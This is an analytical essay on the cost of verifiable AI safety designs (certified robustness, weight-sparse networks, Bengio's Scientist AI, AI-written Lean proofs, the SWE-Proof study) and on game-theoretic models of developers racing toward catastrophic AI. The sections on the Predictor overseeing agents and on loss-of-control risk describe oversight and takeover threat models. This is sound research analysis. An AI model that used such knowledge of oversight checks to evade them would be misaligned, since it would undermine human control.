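Suppose, for illustration, that a specification and its tools cost 100 million dollars to build, and that checking one model against them costs 2 million. If only one model uses them, its guarantee costs 102 million. If twenty models share them, the average cost per model falls to 7 million. Sharing could work well for an electrical grid, where the safe voltage limits stay the same when the operator buys a better controller.

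Sharing specifications and proofs reduces the development tax but not the performance tax. The tank still runs cooler every day than it could, however many other plants use the same proof. A design that needs 100 times as much computation needs it for each new model and each answer. Reuse therefore helps most when the main expense is writing specifications and proofs, and least when the design itself limits what the system can do.

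### Accuracy lost to certified robustness

Among trained networks, researchers have measured how much performance a verifiable design gives up most directly in image classifiers. A change to a picture too small for people to see can make an ordinary classifier give the wrong label. A network with certified robustness comes with a proof that, for a particular picture, no change below a certain size will alter the label.

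One way to obtain the proof is to limit how fast the network's output can change. Suppose a network scores a picture, and a score above zero means "cat". If the score never changes by more than K times the change in the picture, K is called a Lipschitz constant. A picture that scores 0.5 is then guaranteed to keep the label "cat" under any change smaller than 0.5 if K is 1, but only under changes smaller than 0.05 if K is 10.

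The constants of successive layers multiply. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024 for the whole network, which makes the certificate almost useless. Designers therefore hold every layer to a constant of 1, often by using matrices that preserve distances, as a rotation does. The network then cannot turn a small difference between two pictures into a large difference between their scores, even when that small difference is what distinguishes two breeds of dog.

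In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this kind of design to two billion parameters and tested it on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They trained one network for changes up to a radius of 36/255 and another for changes up to a radius of 1. The first labelled 57.0% of unaltered photographs correctly, and was both correct and certified on 41.2%. The second scored 41.0% and 22.4%. Protecting against changes seven times as large therefore lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 percentage points. Classifiers without certificates had passed 90% on ImageNet by 2021, though with much larger training sets, so the total loss in accuracy is probably around 30 points or more.

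That is a lot of capability to give up for a narrow guarantee. A change of radius 1, spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each colour value by less than one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The certificate also covers only the label's stability, so the label can still be wrong.

Larger networks recover some of the lost accuracy. When Hu and colleagues made a network four times as wide, its ordinary accuracy on a 400-category subset of ImageNet rose from 40.5% to 51.7%, and its certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Other methods give up less accuracy by adding random noise to the computation. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 72.3% ordinary accuracy on ImageNet for one such method, and 32.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5. However, certificates based on averaging over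 noise are usually probabilistic, while the Lipschitz bound holds with certainty.

Neither result transfers easily to language models. Hu and colleagues had to leave out attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different parts of a text, because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control. Stability is also the wrong goal for much of language. An assistant should respond differently to "open the valve" and "do not open the valve", even though they differ by only two words.

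### Readable networks

A different kind of design makes the network simple enough to inspect. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. A weight is a learned number that sets the strength of one connection, so setting it to zero removes the connection. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers could isolate the parts of a model that performed a given task, and these parts were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted text equally well.

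For example, a string in Python must end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In one sparse model, one neuron detects that a quotation mark has appeared and another identifies whether it is single or double. An attention head then copies this information to the end of the string. The full mechanism has 12 parts and 9 connections.

Researchers can use such descriptions to predict a model's mistakes. They found that one model tracked nested lists by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

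Gao and colleagues manually interpreted circuits for only three tasks, which they chose because they looked simple, and spent about a day of one researcher's time on each. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that researchers can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, which is not true of dense models. These explanations are useful, but they cover what a weight does on typical inputs, and a guarantee requires proof of what the model will do on every input.

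Gao and colleagues estimate that even partly transparent sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capability, and they had not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

The estimate counts against Tegmark and Omohundro's expectation that developers could turn a network's skills into verifiable code without losing performance. It does not refute that expectation, because they proposed extracting skills from a finished network, while the sparse models had to learn under the restriction. Gao and colleagues also tried a method closer to extraction, training a sparse model to mirror a dense one layer by layer. They could then change a feature in the sparse model and shift the dense model's output in the expected direction,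 but they call these results preliminary.

Dalrymple and colleagues prefer a separate world model to a readable network, pointing out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. Where the same is true of a real task, a verifier can check an opaque system's actions against simple rules, so the developer doesn't have to make the whole strategy readable.

### From extra computation to delay

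A developer can also think of an overhead in computation as a delay. Suppose that the effective compute available to frontier developers grows g-fold each year, where "effective" means that the figure also counts improvements in algorithms. Suppose too that a verifiable design needs k times as much of it as an ordinary design to reach the same capability. A developer who spends a full frontier budget on the verifiable design then gets what an ordinary design offered when budgets were k times smaller. If that was D months ago, then g^(D/12) = k, and so

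D = 12 ln k / ln g.

The table gives the delay in months for three growth rates. The rates are assumptions for illustration, not estimates of actual growth.

| Extra computation (k) | g = 4 | g = 10 | g = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.0 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 times | 19.9 | 12.0 | 8.1 |
| 100 times | 39.9 | 24.0 | 16.2 |
| 1,000 times | 59.8 | 36.0 | 24.4 |

At tenfold annual growth, the overhead of weight-sparse models would put them two to three years behind the frontier. Leike's two-answer model, with k = 2, would be less than four months behind. To stay within three months of the frontier at the same growth rate, a design could use at most 10^(3/12), or about 1.8, times the usual computation.

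The delay depends on the logarithm of k, so even large improvements in efficiency shorten it only gradually. Gao and colleagues see considerable room to reduce the compute that sparse training needs. If they cut the overhead from 100 times to 10 times, the delay at tenfold growth would halve to a year. Faster growth also shortens the delay, but capabilities then change more each month, so the developer may not end up closer to its competitors.

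The formula leaves out several things that would probably increase the sparse design's disadvantage. It assumes that more computation always closes the gap, which nobody has shown for sparse models at frontier scale. It assumes that new algorithms help both designs equally, but a network that cannot use attention will not benefit from improvements to attention. It omits the time needed to write specifications and proofs. It also counts the overhead only in training. A company that waited two years to train its sparse model would still use about 100 times as much computation for every answer as a competitor offering the same capability with a dense one.

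### Scientist AI has no measured cost yet

Bengio's own proposal, Scientist AI, would avoid the trade-off if it worked as intended. It is the main project of LawZero, an organisation Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The central part of Scientist AI is a Predictor, a model that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own.

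*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method intended to keep goals out of its Predictor. Ordinary language models learn to continue text that people wrote, and may pick up human drives from it. The Predictor's training data would instead separate facts from claims. A sentence from a website would enter as "this author claimed x on this date", while direct measurements and proven statements would enter as facts. Training would reward the Predictor for explaining this fixed data and never for what happens after someone acts on its predictions.

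The Predictor could then supervise other systems. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates the probability of various harms, and separate code prevents the action if the estimates exceed a threshold.

Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. To cause the kind of harm the bound covers, a Predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many queries. They argue that such Predictors are extremely rare among those that training could produce, and that nothing in training selects for them. If both assumptions hold, the probability of ending up with one is small. The bound does not cover deliberate misuse of a sound Predictor or mistakes caused by too little data or computation. It also measures the harm expected from the available evidence,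 which may leave out hazards that nobody has recognised.

Bengio and colleagues say that the constraints that make the Predictor accurate also penalize deception. On that view, safety and capability would improve together, and a verifiable design could give up almost no capability. But for the step that turns raw text into labelled claims and facts, they give only a list of requirements, not a finished algorithm. In November 2026, Be Giant still described the system as under development, so there is no complete system whose performance can be compared with a frontier model's.

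Several features of the design might put it at a disadvantage. Developers have to process an enormous amount of text before training begins. To answer a hard question, the system may sample several possible explanations and average over them, which takes more computation than answering directly. It will sometimes withhold an answer that an ordinary model would give. Its training also excludes any reinforcement learning that rewards a model for bringing about preferred outcomes in the world, which could matter for agents. LawZero would supply agency through separate, auditable code, and it is unknown how well that would compete with agents trained to succeed.

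### Proofs written by AI

Formally verified programs, such as the operating-system core seL4, have also long taken a great deal of skilled labour to produce, as Ammann acknowledges in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann argued that AI would soon do much of this work, and noted in early 2025 that the success rate of AI systems on miniF2F, a collection of competition problems in formal mathematics, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year.

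That prediction has held up well. In 2026, several systems solved all or nearly all of miniF2F. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, an Amazon Web Services system that proved 669 of 672 problems from a well-known university competition and all six from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad.

All of these proofs are written in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step, so nobody has to trust the AI system that found the proof. EasyProver keeps the statement fixed so the AI cannot replace it with an easier one. A main agent splits the problem into smaller claims and passes them to other agents, with more than 300 agents for the hardest proofs. A separate final check rejects any proof that contains a gap or relies on an unapproved assumption.

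The same method works on software. A verification tool can break the question of whether a program meets its specification into many logical statements, called verification conditions. On a benchmark of 600 such conditions from industrial software, general language models in an earlier study had proved at most 1.67%, and specialised provers at most 3.00%. EasyProver settled 597, proving 588 and disproving nine. It also settled all 189 tasks in VERINA, a benchmark of verified programming. The VERINA paper reported a best result of 4.9% in a single attempt in 2025, but a system from the company Harmonic settled 183 of the tasks that same year. The lowest of these earlier scores came from models with far less help in searching for proofs, so the comparison does not show how much the underlying models have improved.

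Code closer to what programmers run is harder to verify. For example, a computer that stores numbers in 32 bits cannot hold a sum that is too large, so a proof must also show that no sum exceeds the limit. Ganguly and colleagues had an AI agent write programs in the language Rust, translated them into Lean, and generated statements about their behaviour. With 30 minutes for each statement, EasyProver proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000 (52.7%). It proved 84.1% of statements about unusual inputs but only 31.0% of those that specified everything a program must do. More time might raise these rates, but each program was a single function that solved a self-contained puzzle, and the method could not handle common features such as hash tables, so large software systems remain a much bigger challenge.

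These advances reduce the development tax for the software around a model. Such a prover could easily verify the gate that stops the tank's heater, or the code that holds back a large payment until a person signs. EasyProver uses an Anthropic model without further training, so its developers could swap in a better model and keep the rest, which also supports the argument for reuse.

Proving something about a trained network is different from proving that its code is correct. The code is short and consists mostly of multiplication and addition. A prover could show that it carries out the arithmetic correctly, but the proof would hold equally for a harmless network and a dangerous one, because the difference lies in billions of learned numbers. Proving more than that requires some structure in those numbers that the proof can use. LipNeXt has such structure because its designers imposed it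 during training, which made the network less accurate. Better provers do not recover that lost accuracy.

### When the specification is the bottleneck

In an objection that Ammann quotes, Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but argued that many of the greatest difficulties arise earlier, in modelling the world and specifying what the system should do. If so, the number of proofs AI can write is a poor guide to how much the safety tax has fallen.

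In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) provide a good test of this for software. They started with 500 real bug reports and change requests, each with a known correct solution. For each one, they produced a formal specification, a program that met it and a machine-checked proof. They then gave the original requests to Claude Opus 4.8 under different conditions and ran hidden tests on the results.

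| What the model received or had to do | Requests resolved |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 85.0% |
| Write its own specification and verify code against it | 83.8–85.6% |
| The request and the places in the code to change | 88.2% |
| A correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% |

The ranges cover three verification tools. A correct specification helped the model a great deal, but one it wrote itself did not help. Only part of the gain from the correct specification came from learning where to make the change. The model had little trouble with the proofs. In a stricter version of the second condition, a request counted as resolved only if the code passed the hidden tests, a proof showed that the code met the model's own specification, and automated judges agreed that the proven code matched the submitted code. Between 84.0% and 85.4% still qualified.

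This is almost the same as the 85.0% that the model resolved without any proof, although the figures do not count the extra time and computation. But the small difference reflects what the proofs covered. When Ma and colleagues had the model write specifications as a separate task, only 56% passed an audit. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was that the specification covered only part of the requested behaviour. If a repair requires changes to two functions and the specification describes only one, even a flawless proof does not show that the other is correct.

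The model's specifications also tended to be wrong on the same requests as its code. When it failed to resolve a request, 92.3% of its specifications failed the audit, compared with 50.5% when it succeeded. A model that misunderstands a request is likely to write the misunderstanding into the specification and then prove that its code conforms to that specification. A regulator who accepted specifications from the system that wrote the code would therefore get the least protection where the code is most likely to be wrong.

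Even so, tests are not a better alternative. The share of requests that counted as resolved fell from 85.0% to 58.2% when an automated auditor looked for inputs on which the model's solutions behaved differently from the known correct ones. When the model received a correct formal specification, code that passed the tests nearly always had a valid proof too, so requiring a proof lowered the average share of requests resolved by only 0.9 percentage points. When it received a specification in structured ordinary language instead, its solutions passed the tests for 97.8% of requests, but passed both the tests and the audit for only 80.0%. Ma and colleagues caution that their auditors were language models, whose verdicts are evidence and not proof. They also had to assume that their descriptions of the surrounding, unchanged code were accurate, much as the tank's proof assumes an accurate thermometer.

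The study's tools could be reused on a second collection of larger tasks, where they worked for 242 of 266. But every task still needed its own specification, and the AI agents wrote these by consulting the correct solution and the hidden tests, which a developer creating something new doesn't have.

For software, Dickson's objection is largely right, although the 52.7% success rate on translated Rust shows that proving is still a problem. These experiments do not test Ammann's reply, which proposed that AI help people write specifications by pointing out gaps and producing surprising examples of what the current wording allows, with experts remaining responsible for the result. Ma and colleagues had the model work alone. A person who knew what the request was for might notice a missing function quickly, but involving them would use some of the labour that automation was meant to save.

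The benchmarks also leave out most of what Dickson meant by modelling. A Python function's behaviour follows from its code and the code it calls, and a computer can run all of that code thousands of times to look for errors. A world model for a chemical plant or a DNA synthesiser needs facts about equipment and biology, which people would still have to measure even if provers became faster.

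## What competition does to a developer that accepts the cost

A developer that accepts a safety tax may lose business to developers that refuse it. Several researchers have used game theory to work out when this happens, though most of the numbers in their models are assumptions. They largely agree on why developers cut corners on safety, but not on whether only a law can stop them.

### A game between two developers

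Suppose two equally able developers compete for a market worth 100. Each decides whether to use a verifiable design without knowing what the other will do. If they make the same choice, they are equally fast and take 50 each. If only one uses a verifiable design, its system is less capable and arrives later, so it takes 20 and its rival takes 80.

Unverified systems may also cause a catastrophe that destroys the whole market. The probability of catastrophe is zero if both developers verify, 10% if one does not, and 20% if neither does. A developer's expected payoff is its share of the market multiplied by the probability that no catastrophe happens. For example, a developer that skips verification while its rival verifies has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 80 = 72.

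| Expected payoff to a developer that | if its rival verifies | if its rival skips verification |
|---|---|---|
| verifies | 50 | 18 |
| skips verification | 72 | 40 |

A developer expects more from skipping verification whatever its rival does. It expects 72 rather than 50 if the rival verifies, and 40 rather than 18 if the rival skips. Skipping is therefore the dominant choice for both developers. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which they expect 40 each although they would have expected 50 each if both had verified. Both know the danger and stand to lose everything, but a developer that verifies alone removes only half of the risk and gives up more than half of its sales.

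A law that requires both developers to verify solves this problem by taking away the choice, and each gets 50. A developer that would never verify alone has a good reason to ask for such a law. It has an even better reason to seek an exemption for itself, which would be worth 72, so its support depends on whether it expects the law to bind its rival.

This assumes that the market is still worth 100 when both systems are verified, but customers might pay less for less capable products. Each developer could expect 40 from racing and would get half the market under the rule, so the rule leaves them better off only if the market is worth more than 80. Below that, they would oppose the rule, but the public might still want it, because the developers' payoffs don't include losses to people outside the industry. If a catastrophe would cost those people 1,000, the race imposes an expected loss of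 200 on them, which is twice the value of the whole market.

### How competitive a verifiable design must be

Without a law, verification can survive only if a developer that verifies alone loses little by it. Let v be the part of the market that it keeps. A rival that skips verification then expects 0.9 × (100 − v). When the other developer verifies, skipping does not pay if

50 ≥ 0.9 × (100 − v), which means v ≥ 44.4.

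When the other developer skips verification, verifying is worthwhile if 0.9 × v ≥ 40, which again gives v ≥ 44.4. Above this threshold both developers verify voluntarily, and below it neither does. A verifiable design therefore has to keep about 89% of the sales it would have had on equal terms.

The threshold depends on how dangerous the developers think unverified systems are. If each unverified system adds a probability p of catastrophe, the threshold is 50 × (1 − 2p)/(1 − p). At p = 1%, the threshold is 49.5, so almost any safety tax is too much. For a lone verifier that keeps only 20, p would have to be 37.5%, or a 75% chance of catastrophe if both developers skip verification. Developers who think the danger is small therefore won't voluntarily accept a large tax, however sincere they are.

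*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes that the real race has this structure. The objection has some force, because the structure changes if one unverified system is already very dangerous and a second adds little danger. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 40% with one unverified system and 45% with two. Skipping verification while the rival verifies now yields 48, so a developer has no reason to skip if its rival verifies. If the rival skips, verifying yields only 12, compared with 27.5 for skipping as well. Each developer is therefore willing to verify if it trusts the other to do the same. A law would still help, mainly by giving them that trust.

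### More competitors and more information

Real developers can also choose how careful to be, and there are more than two of them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

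When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. The teams also have a level of enmity, e. At e = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. In return, it accepts an extra risk ε of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. The gain and the cost balance at

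s = μ/(e × n),

or at full safety if μ is at least e × n. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Additional rivals make each team less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

All the teams end up with the same level of safety, so none gains an advantage by cutting it. The simplest argument for a common rule is that forcing every team to choose full safety would remove the danger and leave each team's chance of winning at 1/n.

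Information about capabilities makes the outcome worse. With the same values of μ and e, the probability of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five, whether teams know only their own capability or everyone's. When all capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival has to cut safety to stay ahead. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut safety for a chance of winning. In that second case, extra teams reduce the danger instead of increasing it if skill matters enough, because a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

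*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that, above a critical market size, competition can make firms race towards an outcome they expect to be bad for them. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. By this reasoning, a guarantee requirement with high fixed costs would make the race safer, because it would probably drive out small developers. It would also protect large developers from competition, and a model of catastrophe risk can easily leave out the harm from that.

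### When a safety rule costs more than it saves

A rule that binds all developers is not always worth having. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulate a population of developers that tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. A safe developer advances one step per round. An unsafe developer advances s steps, but with probability p a setback wipes out its gains. The case most relevant to frontier AI is a short race for a very large prize.

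If all developers are unsafe, they reach the prize s times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p. As a group, they therefore do better if all are safe when p is above 1 − 1/s. However, an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half, so safe behaviour prevails without outside help only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the two boundaries are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone. Developers there would all be better off working safely, but competition pushes them into unsafe work, so regulation helps. Above 78%, developers choose safety without regulation. Below 33%, unsafe development is better overall in the model, so a rule against it would reduce welfare.

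These percentages would be a poor guide for a law on catastrophic risk because the model leaves out harm to anyone outside the race. It defines "welfare" as the developers' average payoff, and the setback falls on the developer that caused it. The boundaries stay the same if the developers share the loss. A 30% risk that may be acceptable for a company's investment is too high for a catastrophe.

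If the safety tax falls until unsafe work is only 1.1 times as fast as safe work, the formula puts the dilemma zone between 9% and 70% risk. Better verification tools would therefore make a common rule worthwhile at much lower levels of risk. They would also make developers more willing to be safe without a rule, though only when the risk is high.

A government can also reward safety instead of punishing its absence. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe developers that can either slow down unsafe rivals or speed up other safe developers, losing some of their own speed either way. In the dilemma zone, penalties usually work better. A penalty that brings an unsafe rival to a complete stop favours safety throughout the zone, even if it also stops the punisher. Rewards help only if they speed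 up the recipient more than they slow down the giver.

When the risk is low, penalties can suppress unsafe development that would have left the developers better off. Rewards do not have this effect in the model. Han and colleagues therefore suggest rewards while the level of risk is unknown, and penalties once there is good reason to think it is high. A guarantee requirement resembles the strongest penalty, since it stops an unverified system completely. Public funding for shared specifications and proof tools would be closer to a reward.

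### Dearer computation and subsidies

Governments might instead influence the race through the price of computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computation and divide it between performance and safety. Performance grows with the computation used for it, raised to a power β. The odds of avoiding a disaster grow with the computation used for safety, raised to a power α, and are divided by performance raised to a power θ. The safety tax is represented by θ, and a high value means that more capable systems are much harder to make safe.

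Suppose α and β are both 0.5. If θ is 2, a developer that doubles its spending on each activity multiplies the odds of a safe outcome by 2^0.5/2^1, or about 0.71, so cheap computation makes the race more dangerous. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling multiplies the odds by about 1.19. In general, when developers are identical, a higher price for computation improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β. Higher prices could partly replace a common rule when the safety tax is steep, but would do harm when it is low.

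A government could also subsidise one careful developer so that it can compete with less careful ones. In the two-developer game, this would mean raising the lone verifier's share from 20 to 44.4. Jensen and colleagues find that a sufficiently large subsidy makes the probability of disaster arbitrarily low, because the rivals can hardly compete and the favoured developer can afford to be both fast and safe. But a small subsidy can increase the danger if it goes to a developer only somewhat more concerned about safety than its rivals, because the rivals may cut corners to keep up.

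This warning is useful to anyone considering modest grants for verified developers, but the evidence for it is limited. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computer at many settings of the model but did not prove them. The result for large subsidies also assumes that the winner's reward is fixed. A developer that valued faster progress for its own sake might spend the subsidy on performance.

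### Restraint without a law

Developers compete repeatedly, and each can respond to what the others do. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and the leaders of several rival companies soon supported the idea. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

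Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, a fraction of full speed. If the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This risk grows or stays the same as the gap widens. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

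Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, and find three possible situations:

- If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), universal racing is stable, and firms that start level cannot keep to the pace of safety knowledge permanently.
- If it is between that value and (1 − g)α, both universal racing and mutual restraint are stable.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, mutual restraint is stable and universal racing is not.

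The first boundary compares two firms racing with two firms holding back. The second applies to a firm that loses more by slowing down because its rival races regardless. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, which lies between them, both firms would prefer that both hold back, but neither can bring this about alone. In one example, a leader that waits for its racing rival to catch up, and then races too, earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

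When the hazard is in the middle range, a common rule could move both firms from racing to restraint. They would then have less reason to break it than in the one-shot game, because each knows that if it speeds up, the other will too. When the hazard is low, both firms prefer the race, so a rule would have to overcome opposition from the whole industry. Faster progress in safety widens the range in which restraint is stable, which suggests that better verification tools would help both voluntary restraint and a law.

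The threat of retaliation works only if firms can see what their rivals are doing. If a firm can keep a new model secret for a period L, it can build a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival reacts. In the middle range, restraint can fail if L is too long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the period of secrecy.

This appears to contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information increases danger. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose a level of safety once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can change course after seeing what the other has done. The second assumption seems closer to an industry in which the same companies release new models year after year. If so, a guarantee requirement would have a useful side effect, because the documents developers filed would reveal some of their progress.

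### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a common rule might achieve in a scenario where three developers race through a "takeoff period". The period begins with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. More capable models and faster progress both increase the danger, but safety knowledge accumulates over time and reduces the danger from both.

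A catastrophe caused by any of the three developers destroys the stakes of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one of them wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total stake. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a developer's odds of winning against that rival by 2.5.

In the race, each developer spends 50% of its computing power on capability research. The takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Gan compares this with a common rule that gives every developer the same research share, set to maximise their joint payoff. Under that rule, the period lasts 69 months and the probability falls to 5.8%.

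Only the second pair of numbers is a result of the model. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also sets the research share at 50%, then adjusts how strongly the prize rewards an early arrival until the developers in the model choose that share. The size of the prize, the number of developers and a six-month doubling time for computing power are also assumptions. The model therefore calculates how much a common rule would help if a race were this dangerous, without testing whether it would be.

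The rule still helps when the assumed danger is smaller. When Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% probability of catastrophe in the race, the common rule lowers that probability to 3.8%. This is a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the earlier calculation.

The developers race because each counts only part of the danger it creates but receives all the benefit of arriving early. Gan measures the danger by cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period. A coordinated industry would accept another month of delay if it reduced cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, while a racing developer would demand a reduction of 8.3 points. Of this, 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize, 0.5 from the danger that a developer imposes on its rivals, and 0.25 from ordinary impatience.

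The ideal rule allows only 0.06% of computing power for capability research, which is nearly a halt, and delays the end of the period by more than four years. If the delay is limited to 12 months, the best share for capability research is 7.7% and the probability of catastrophe is still 47%. That is a large improvement on 75%, but most of the remaining benefit requires a much longer delay.

#### More safety spending without a speed limit

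Gan also considers a rule that makes every developer devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, five times the original share, without limiting capability research. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. Adding a common limit on capability research lowers it to 4.1%. Without the limit, developers respond to the lower danger by moving all their remaining computing power into capability research.

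This response is probably exaggerated. The model leaves customer revenue out of the developers' payoffs, so they can stop serving customers at no cost. A real company would need that revenue to pay for its computers. But the direction of the effect is plausible, since making each step safer also makes taking the next step quickly more attractive.

Voluntary restraint by one developer also achieves little. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06%, the others slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe is 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the common rule would achieve. Gan expects that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 will not slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

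Gan's most surprising result is that open source would lead developers to choose the same slow pace as under the common rule, without being forced to. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each developer's research would also advance all the others and raise the danger for everyone in the same proportion.

Gan presents this as an ideal case. In practice, publications come late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what domestic companies publish. The model also covers loss of control over AI but not misuse, so it leaves out one of the main objections to publishing powerful AI methods. The result is better evidence about what drives the race than about what a government should do.

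#### What the threshold means in months

Gan's assumption about how much a month's lead improves a developer's odds also shows how demanding the 44.4% threshold is. Under that assumption, a lone verifier with one rival would have a 44.4% chance of the prize if it arrived about three months late and a 20% chance if it arrived about 18 months late.

If effective compute grows tenfold each year, a verifiable design that needed twice the usual computation would just miss the threshold. At the same rate of growth, a developer using weight-sparse networks would be two to three years behind and have a chance of only 6% to 14%. These figures are rough because they combine a fitted number with an invented game, but they suggest that voluntary verification requires a nearly competitive design.

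### How people behaved in a race

All these models rely on assumptions about how decision-makers respond to rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested such assumptions with people. They recruited participants through the online platform Prolific and analysed the choices of 338 of them, from 172 pairs. Each participant played a company racing another to develop a technology.

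In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward 1 step, while unsafe development moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency, and players who tied shared the prize.

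Unsafe choices also created a risk for the player who made them. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, reaching a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for someone who was unsafe in every round. With a maximum of 60%, a player who was unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

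Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and neither was confirmed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% did not choose unsafe development significantly less often than those facing 60%. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

The findings about competition come from later, exploratory analyses. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous choice. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen safe development, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe development.

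Players who were behind also tended to choose unsafe development more often, but the evidence for this is weak. When both players had just been safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of an unsafe choice. This was barely significant in one full version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just been unsafe while the rival was safe, the estimates suggest that leaders were instead slightly more likely to be unsafe again.

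The paper's title therefore overstates the findings. According to the paper's discussion of limitations, the associations should not be read as causes, because a player's position results from both players' earlier choices. Every pair also competed under the same rules, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved with less competition. And the players risked only their own winnings, while frontier developers may endanger everyone.

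The stronger finding, that people respond to unsafe behaviour by behaving unsafely themselves, fits Fudenberg and Koh's account of restraint that lasts only while both sides keep to it. It also supports a practical argument for a common rule. If one developer's visible corner-cutting encourages others to do the same, preventing the first violation also reduces the risk of later ones.

### What a common rule would have to control

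When the danger is large, the models give much stronger support for a rule that binds every competitor than for individual restraint. But none of them includes a guarantee requirement. Gan's rule limits the amount of capability research, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose only how fast to develop. In the other models, developers choose directly how careful to be or how much to spend on safety. How far the models support a guarantee requirement depends on how it would work in practice.

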